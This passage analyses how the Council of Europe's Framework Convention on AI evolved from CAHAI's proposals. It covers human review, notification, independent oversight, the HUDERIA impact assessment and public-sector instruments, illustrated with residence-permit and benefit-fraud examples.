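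Article 15 of the treaty requires "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights", in accordance with applicable international and domestic law, where an AI system significantly affects the enjoyment of human rights. The explanatory report says these should, "for instance", include human oversight, with people reviewing a decision before or after it takes effect. The report encourages states to provide human review, but the treaty does not require it.

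The option of dealing with a human instead of an AI system lasted slightly longer. The June 2022 draft reduced it from a right to an option "where appropriate", and it was gone by December 2023. Under the final Article 15, Parties only have to seek to ensure that people are notified when they interact with AI, as appropriate for the context. According to the explanatory report, this would apply to chatbots on government websites, but not where the use of AI is obvious or where notification would defeat the system's purpose, as in some police work.

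The first three drafts of the treaty did not include protection for whistle-blowers. The December 2023 draft contained a short article on it, entirely in square brackets, but the final treaty has none. The explanatory report calls protection from retaliation "one option, in some cases" and refers to a 2014 Council of Europe recommendation on whistle-blowers. Some negotiators may have considered that recommendation sufficient, but it is not binding. The omission matters because employees may be the only people who know that a company has ignored a dangerous fault.

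The final treaty kept CAHAI's proposal for independent supervision more fully than the others. Article 26 requires each Party to have one or more oversight mechanisms that act independently and impartially and have the necessary powers, expertise and resources. These mechanisms must oversee compliance with all of the treaty's obligations, whereas in the first two drafts they focused on the rules on risk and impact assessment.

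However, the standard of independence is flexible. Parties may use existing bodies, and the explanatory report accepts oversight functions "embedded within particular government bodies", provided they are distant enough from the relevant actors in the executive and legislature. A unit inside an interior ministry might therefore qualify to supervise the ministry's own AI systems. This would be cheaper than creating a new regulator, but the people affected might trust it less.

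### An example: a residence permit and a loan

Suppose an immigration office refuses someone a residence permit after an AI system advises against granting it. An official signs the decision but relies heavily on the advice.

The Elements would let an applicant demand meaningful information about the AI system's role in a decision, human review of that decision and an effective remedy. The right to review would apply even if an official signed the decision, because CAHAI included decisions that AI merely informs. The office responsible could refuse a review only if it had overriding legitimate grounds.

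The June 2022 draft would have given the applicant similar rights, because the system had substantially informed the decision. It also provided for an explanation in plain language, where appropriate, with enough information to challenge the refusal. The state could have restricted these rights by law, for reasons such as national security or crime prevention, if the restriction was necessary and proportionate.

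Under the treaty, the applicant's protections depend largely on whether the system significantly affects human rights, which the explanatory report leaves to the Party to judge. The case for meeting this threshold is stronger if a refusal separates a family than if it affects only a person's career plans. If the system meets the threshold, Article 14 requires measures to give the applicant enough information to contest the decision, "where appropriate and applicable", and an effective way to complain to a competent authority. The applicant could insist on human review only if other law provided for it, but would keep any existing right to appeal to a court or to bring a case under the European Convention on Human Rights.

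If a private bank used AI to refuse the same person a loan, the Elements would allow that person to seek a remedy, learn that the bank had used AI and choose to deal with a human. The mandatory right to human review would not apply because the bank is not part of the public sector.

Under the June 2022 draft, the refusal would probably have affected the applicant's "interests", which was enough to trigger a right to human review. Under the January 2023 draft, the applicant would have had to show an effect on human rights, for example because the system discriminated against people of a certain ethnic origin.

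The treaty offers the least certainty. If the applicant's country has chosen to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, the safeguards in Articles 14 and 15 extend to the bank, subject to the same threshold. If not, the applicant depends on whatever "other appropriate measures" the country has taken. National or EU law may give better protection. EU data protection law, for instance, provides for human intervention in certain fully automated decisions.

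### Whether the duties are too general

The main criticism of these provisions is that a government can comply with them while changing very little. Parties may "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing laws can be enough. Many duties apply only "as appropriate", or only require a Party to "seek to" achieve something. Article 14 requires remedies only to the extent that a Party's international obligations already do, and in line with its domestic legal system. The treaty therefore leaves it mostly unclear what a person can demand from a public authority.

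According to the explanatory report, the drafters deliberately wrote the principles "at a high level of generality" so that Parties could apply them in changing circumstances. Each Party already has its own human rights rules, courts and supervisory bodies, and uses AI in many different settings, so a detailed procedure that works in one country might duplicate or contradict the law in another. Article 21 prevents the treaty's general wording from reducing the protection people already have under other rules, and Article 22 allows Parties to provide more.

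This defence is convincing for supervision. Countries divide responsibility differently between data protection authorities, equality bodies and sectoral regulators, and requiring a single new authority could have made oversight worse. Stoyanova argues that abstract wording does not necessarily weaken an obligation, and that applies here too, because Article 26 still sets standards for independence, powers and resources.

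Differences between legal systems do not fully explain the omission of a binding right to human review. CAHAI had already left the details of its general safeguards to national law, and the June 2022 draft did the same for human review while also allowing restrictions. Countries could therefore have organised reviews differently and still guaranteed that people could obtain one. A binding right might have discouraged some states from joining, but that is a separate argument about what governments were willing to accept.

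Once the treaty is in force, the Conference of the Parties could make the duties more specific through recommendations, and the Parties could add further instruments.

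## Impact assessment and public-sector instruments

CAHAI's plan to match legal duties to risk required a way to assess AI systems. In Part III of the Elements, CAHAI outlined a human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment (HUDERIA) and proposed further rules for public bodies that use AI.

### The assessment CAHAI proposed

An impact assessment is a structured attempt to work out whom a system could harm and how, preferably before anyone uses it. In the Elements, CAHAI called it "useful and necessary" to supplement the treaty with a non-binding model for such assessments. States could still make the assessments themselves compulsory for some systems.

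The initial review, which every AI system would undergo, would save time and money, because a full assessment would follow only if there were "clear and objective indications" of risk. CAHAI did not say what these indications were and recommended further work on them. The full assessment had four steps:

1. **Risk identification:** find the relevant risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
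2. **Impact assessment:** estimate how likely and how severe the effects are.
3. **Governance assessment:** establish who is responsible for the safeguards, and what role the affected people have.
4. **Mitigation and evaluation:** choose measures to reduce the risks and keep checking whether they work.

For the second step, CAHAI listed criteria that assessors could use. Some cover the system's purpose, technology, complexity, autonomy, transparency, data quality, security and degree of human control. Others cover the likelihood, extent and reversibility of possible harm, how widely and for how long people use the system, and whether it involves vulnerable groups. Assessors would also consider unintended uses.

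The assessment would be repeated after any substantial change to the system, or if someone wanted to use it for a new purpose. The more severe or widespread the impact, the more extensively outsiders would be involved, especially people who neither supply nor use the system but could be harmed by it.

CAHAI considered human rights relatively easy to assess because states have clearly defined, universal obligations to compare a system against. Democracy and the rule of law have fewer such benchmarks. CAHAI partly addressed this by using rights as indicators, since a system that obstructs free elections also damages democracy, and one that makes trials unfair damages the rule of law. Assessors could also look at the system's function in society and at principles such as judicial independence. This approach could still miss some harms. For example, a news feed that slightly favours one party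 might influence an election without violating any single user's rights.

### An example: ranking benefit claims for fraud checks

Suppose a city wants an AI system to rank housing benefit claims so that inspectors can check the most suspicious ones for fraud. The figures here are invented. The city has 40,000 claimants, including 4,000 single parents. In a trial, the system selects 2,000 claimants and inspectors find fraud in 300 cases. In regular use, the city would suspend a claimant's payments during the check.

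The initial review would probably lead to a full assessment, since a public authority would be using the system to make decisions about poor people's income.

**Risk identification.** The assessment team lists discrimination, loss of income, intrusion into private life and the lack of an effective way to object. It adds a risk to the rule of law, because officials might treat a high rank as proof of fraud.

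Of the 2,000 people selected, 600 are single parents, which means the system selected 15% of single parents and about 4% of other claimants. Inspectors find fraud among 10% of the single parents they check and 17% of the others. The system selects single parents more often but is right about them less often, which suggests bias. The city can repay a suspended benefit, but a family that has lost its home in the meantime may not get the home back.

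**Governance assessment.** The supplier can retrain the system, the city decides on suspensions, and inspectors can ignore the ranking. The team finds that nobody handles complaints about being selected, so the city assigns an official to handle them.

**Mitigation and evaluation.** The city decides to suspend payments only after an inspector has found evidence. The supplier removes data that indirectly reveal family status. Every three months, the city compares the ranked checks with a random sample. If it later wants to use the scores to decide which families social workers should visit, it must carry out a new assessment.

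Even if the system would recover €3 million a year, this would not offset the finding of discrimination under CAHAI's approach, because CAHAI did not design the assessment to balance harms against benefits. It explained that such balancing may depend on a country's legal system. The city would consider the benefit later, when it examined whether the interference with people's rights had a basis in law, served a legitimate interest and was necessary and proportionate.

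A legal analysis, *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), argues more fully for this order. Each fundamental right needs separate protection, so good handling of personal data does not make a discriminatory credit-scoring system acceptable. Competing interests may justify an impact, but only after assessors have established how large that impact is. Otherwise, a large financial benefit could hide a serious harm to a small group.

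### The Turing Institute's risk score

CAHAI's policy group asked the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, to turn the group's outline into a working method. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) responded with a proposal of more than 300 pages, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI*. They submitted it in September 2021, before CAHAI adopted the Elements, and published it in February 2022.

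The proposal had four parts: a preliminary risk analysis, a process for involving stakeholders, the impact assessment itself and an "assurance case". In an assurance case, developers present a structured argument, with evidence, that they have met goals such as safety and fairness.

The preliminary analysis was a detailed version of CAHAI's initial review. Developers would answer questions about the system and its context, and some answers would reveal "moderate", "major" or "prohibitive" risk factors. For example, a system had a major risk factor if it was meant for a sector with vulnerable groups who could suffer disproportionately. A prohibitive factor called for preventive action before the project went ahead.

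Developers would then calculate a risk index for each possible harm by adding three scores:

| Component | Score |
|---|---|
| Gravity of the harm | 1 (moderate or minor), 2 (serious), 3 (critical), 4 (catastrophic) |
| People affected | 0.5 (up to 10,000), 1 (up to 100,000), 1.5 (up to 1 million), 2 (more than 1 million) |
| Likelihood | 1 (unlikely), 2 (possible), 3 (likely), 4 (very likely) |

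A total of up to 5 meant low risk, 5.5 to 6 moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 high, and 8 or more very high. In the benefits example, the 40,000 people affected add 1 to the total. If the team considers discrimination likely (3) and its effects serious but temporary (2), the total is 6, or moderate risk. The severity of the effects is debatable, and if the team considers them critical because some families could lose their homes (3), the total is 7, or high risk. The city then has more work to do, because it should involve the affected people comprehensively throughout the project.

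*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* criticises several features of this score. It uses the absolute number of people affected, so a health system that discriminates against all 5,000 patients with a rare disease gets the lowest score for scale. The gravity levels combine seriousness with duration, although a harm can be irreversible without being catastrophic. Severity can contribute up to 6 points and likelihood only 4, with no clear justification for this ratio. The paper also questions whether anyone can define a benchmark for the level of democracy or quantify a system's effect on it.

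The proposal describes a serious, likely harm to fewer than 10,000 people as high risk, but its formula gives 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate.

Leslie and colleagues had anticipated some of these objections. They presented the score as a provisional guide to how much further work a project needed, and developers would revisit it with the affected people during the full assessment. They gave severity more weight because United Nations guidance treats it as the predominant factor in human rights risk. These points answer the objections only in part, because an initial score that is too low could lead developers to consult too few people to discover the mistake.

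### From a treaty appendix to voluntary guidance

CAHAI had said that the HUDERIA model did not need to be part of the treaty. Article 11 of the Council of Europe's June 2022 draft would nevertheless have required Parties to adopt a method, "based on the model set out in the Appendix", for assessing AI systems in both the public and private sectors.

Since the appendix was still unwritten, governments could not tell how much work they would be taking on. Under the draft, the Parties could update the method by revising the appendix, but only by unanimous vote. The new version would take effect thirty days after notification, without another round of ratifications.

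The final treaty has no such appendix, and the HUDERIA became separate, voluntary guidance. The CAI adopted the HUDERIA Methodology, which describes the general process, on 28 November 2024, and the Committee of Ministers approved it on 26 February 2025. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), the ministers' deputies approved the first supporting materials, the resources for context-based risk analysis (COBRA), on 25 February 2026. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), published that April, contains both texts.

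Article 16 of the Framework Convention, by contrast, contains a binding duty to manage risk. Each Party must adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must:

- take account of a system's context and intended use, and of the severity and probability of its impacts;
- consider the views of affected people, where appropriate;
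- apply repeatedly throughout the system's lifecycle;
- include monitoring and documentation; and
- require testing before first use and after significant changes, where appropriate.

The treaty includes much of CAHAI's outline in general terms, but it does not prescribe an initial review of every system or a particular method of assessment. Once it is in force, a Party will have to ensure that someone manages the risks of a city's fraud-detection system, but the city could use a method other than the Council of Europe's HUDERIA. EU countries have another method in the AI Act, which requires public bodies and some companies to assess the effects of certain high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them.

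The Council of Europe has been inconsistent about how the guidance relates to the treaty. The 2026 publication states that the HUDERIA is neither an aid to interpreting the treaty nor "a means for implementing" it. Two months later, CDNET, the committee now in charge, called the HUDERIA Model its "principal operational instrument" for putting the treaty into practice (Council of Europe, *Comments on Congress of Local and Regional Authorities Recommendation 546 (2026)*, 2026). The disclaimer makes clear that Parties may choose other methods, but CDNET evidently hopes they will use this one.

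### How the 2026 guidance differs

The current HUDERIA also has four elements, but they do not match CAHAI's four steps exactly:

| Elements (2021) | HUDERIA (2026) |
|---|---|
| Initial review of every system | COBRA: scoping, risk factors, possible impacts and "triage", which decides how much further work is needed |
| Risk identification | Begins in COBRA and continues in the risk and impact assessment |
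| Impact assessment | Risk and impact assessment, based on scale, scope, reversibility and probability |
| Governance assessment | No separate element; users map roles in COBRA and clarify them in the mitigation plan |
| Mitigation and evaluation | Mitigation plan, followed by repeated review |
| Stakeholder involvement, increasing with the impact | Separate stakeholder engagement process, which users may decide not to run |

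The CAI made the process more flexible than CAHAI had intended. Users of the Methodology may change the order of the elements or apply only some of them. CAHAI had wanted assessors to ensure that stakeholders were involved, but users can now decide whether to involve them.

The guidance is more detailed in other respects. It ranks avoiding a harm first, followed by reducing it, restoring people to their previous situation and, as a last resort, compensating them. The COBRA resources also supply much of the detail missing from CAHAI's initial review, including questions about whether a system influences important decisions in areas such as health care, how many people it could affect and whether the sector has a history of discrimination. The Council of Europe says these resources are neither minimum standards nor examples of best practice.

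The CAI did not adopt the Turing Institute's formula. Under the Methodology, users can combine the risk variables numerically, in a matrix or by qualitative judgement, so two cities could assess the same system by different methods and get results that cannot be compared. But the Methodology avoids two of the problems with the earlier score. It treats reversibility separately from seriousness, and it considers the *proportion* of a group that a system could harm. In the benefits example, this would draw attention to the single parents, who are hidden in the total of 40,000 claimants.

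In a larger departure from CAHAI's proposal, users now weigh benefits against risks. During triage, they use a list of "zero questions" to help them make an initial decision on whether to develop or deploy the system. Several of these questions are useful even without any weighing. They would prompt the city to ask whether existing checks already work well enough, whether its data are representative and whether it has the staff to manage the risks.

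Assessors could decide that the €3 million in recovered money outweighs the harm to single parents before anyone has examined that harm in detail. The Methodology reduces this danger because it includes a separate question on whether the use is incompatible with human rights, and gives human rights priority when users choose how to respond to a risk. CAHAI's order was still safer because it required assessors to establish the harm before considering what might justify it.

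Parts of the HUDERIA are still missing. The 2026 publication refers to materials on stakeholder engagement and on roles and responsibilities that CDNET was due to develop and adopt that year. In June 2026 CDNET still listed both as future modules, together with procurement guidelines. The COBRA resources, lettered A to F, also lack a Resource D, which the CAI had considered including but left out for the time being.

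### A pilot and the problem of capacity

Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues piloted COBRA on a South Korean research tool that shows which genes contribute most to a person's estimated genetic risk of type 2 diabetes (*Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, 2026). One participant worked for the Council of Europe as an administrator on its AI committees, so the evaluation was not independent.

The seven-member human rights and ethics group held an open discussion of the tool and had ChatGPT answer the COBRA questions. The group then checked these answers and selected four main concerns: physical and mental integrity, privacy, discrimination and the effects on children. For example, the tool relied mainly on Korean and Japanese data and might work less well for other people. Insurers or employers might also misuse its results.

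The COBRA questions gave the analysis a clear structure and raised points that had not come up in earlier discussions. However, the AI-generated answers contained errors and were often too general. They were also hard to review because no one in the group could explain them or felt responsible for them. Beuthan and colleagues concluded that a balanced assessment still needed considerable human work.

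This supports a warning in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* that questionnaires alone, especially automated ones, cannot capture a system's context. The pilot provides little evidence about whether the HUDERIA prevents harm, because the tool was still in development and the group tested only the first of the four elements.

The group used ChatGPT partly because it had limited time and expertise, and many small companies and local authorities have the same problem. At a panel in May 2025, summarised in Digital Watch's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025), participants asked how such organisations could manage complex assessments. Jordi Ascensi Sala, who led Andorra's delegation to the CAI, pointed to training, visual tools and shared knowledge libraries.

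Some of this training has begun, with about 90 people attending the first HUDERIA Academy in Strasbourg on 16–18 June, according to the Council of Europe's *AI Risk and Impact Assessment* notice. CDNET announced another for local authorities on 17–19 November 2026. Training will help, but a small town may still struggle to find the mix of legal, technical and social expertise that the Methodology recommends.

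### A separate instrument for public bodies

In chapter XIII of the Elements, CAHAI proposed that a further instrument, binding or non-binding, could regulate AI in the public sector. It would cover what public bodies and their contractors should do at each stage of a project.

| Stage | What the instrument could require |
|---|---|
| Design | Analyse the problem and decide whether AI is suitable; identify the data and document design choices; involve future users and affected people early; carry out a HUDERIA |
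| Procurement | Review the applicable law; adopt purchasing guidelines for AI; include the perspectives of vulnerable groups; consider the effect on public accountability |
| Development | Keep detailed records and logs; test the system; check for bias and unequal treatment |
| Deployment | Ensure human involvement where the risk requires it; arrange independent audits where appropriate and publish the results; collect feedback; provide ways to seek redress |

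Procurement matters because public bodies often buy AI systems instead of building them. A public body may be unable to explain or correct a system later if its contract does not give it access to test results and records. CAHAI also wanted the instrument to address training for officials and digital skills among the public.

The most concrete proposal was for public registers of the AI systems that public bodies use. Each entry would list the system's purpose, the organisations that developed and deployed it, basic information about the model, the result of its HUDERIA and, "where appropriate", performance figures. Claimants in the example could then find out that the city ranks them, and journalists or researchers could compare its system with those of other cities.

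A register that gives too much detail about a fraud-detection system could help people evade it. This is a good reason to withhold the exact ranking criteria, but not to hide the system's existence or the finding that it selects single parents more often.

Russia objected to the proposal when CAHAI adopted the Elements. In its statement in the Council of Europe's report of the final plenary, Russia argued that the need for an additional instrument was "not evident" because the treaty would already cover the public sector. It also wanted chapters XII and XIII interpreted in line with the earlier chapters, to avoid fragmentation.

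The treaty and the new instrument risked overlapping, since both could have dealt with human review and people's right to know that they are interacting with AI. But the treaty's general rules left procurement, audits and registers to other texts, which weakened the objection about overlap.

The June 2022 draft covered some of them. Article 6 would have required public bodies to have a legal basis for using AI and to consider beforehand whether its use was necessary and proportionate. Staff would have received training on each system and its limitations. The final treaty has no separate article on the public sector and does not require registers.

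As of December 2026, the Council of Europe does not appear to have produced a dedicated instrument on AI in the public sector. Russia's objection is unlikely to be the main reason, since the Council expelled Russia only three months after CAHAI's final plenary. The closest equivalent may be CDNET's planned procurement guidelines, which would be voluntary like the rest of the HUDERIA.

On 1 April 2026, the Council of Europe's Congress of Local and Regional Authorities approved Recommendation 546. The Congress noted that many local officials lack the skills and resources to make the best use of AI. It asked for national bodies, standards or mechanisms to support continuous auditing of local AI systems, and for a more standardised approach to buying them. The recommendation does not mention public registers.
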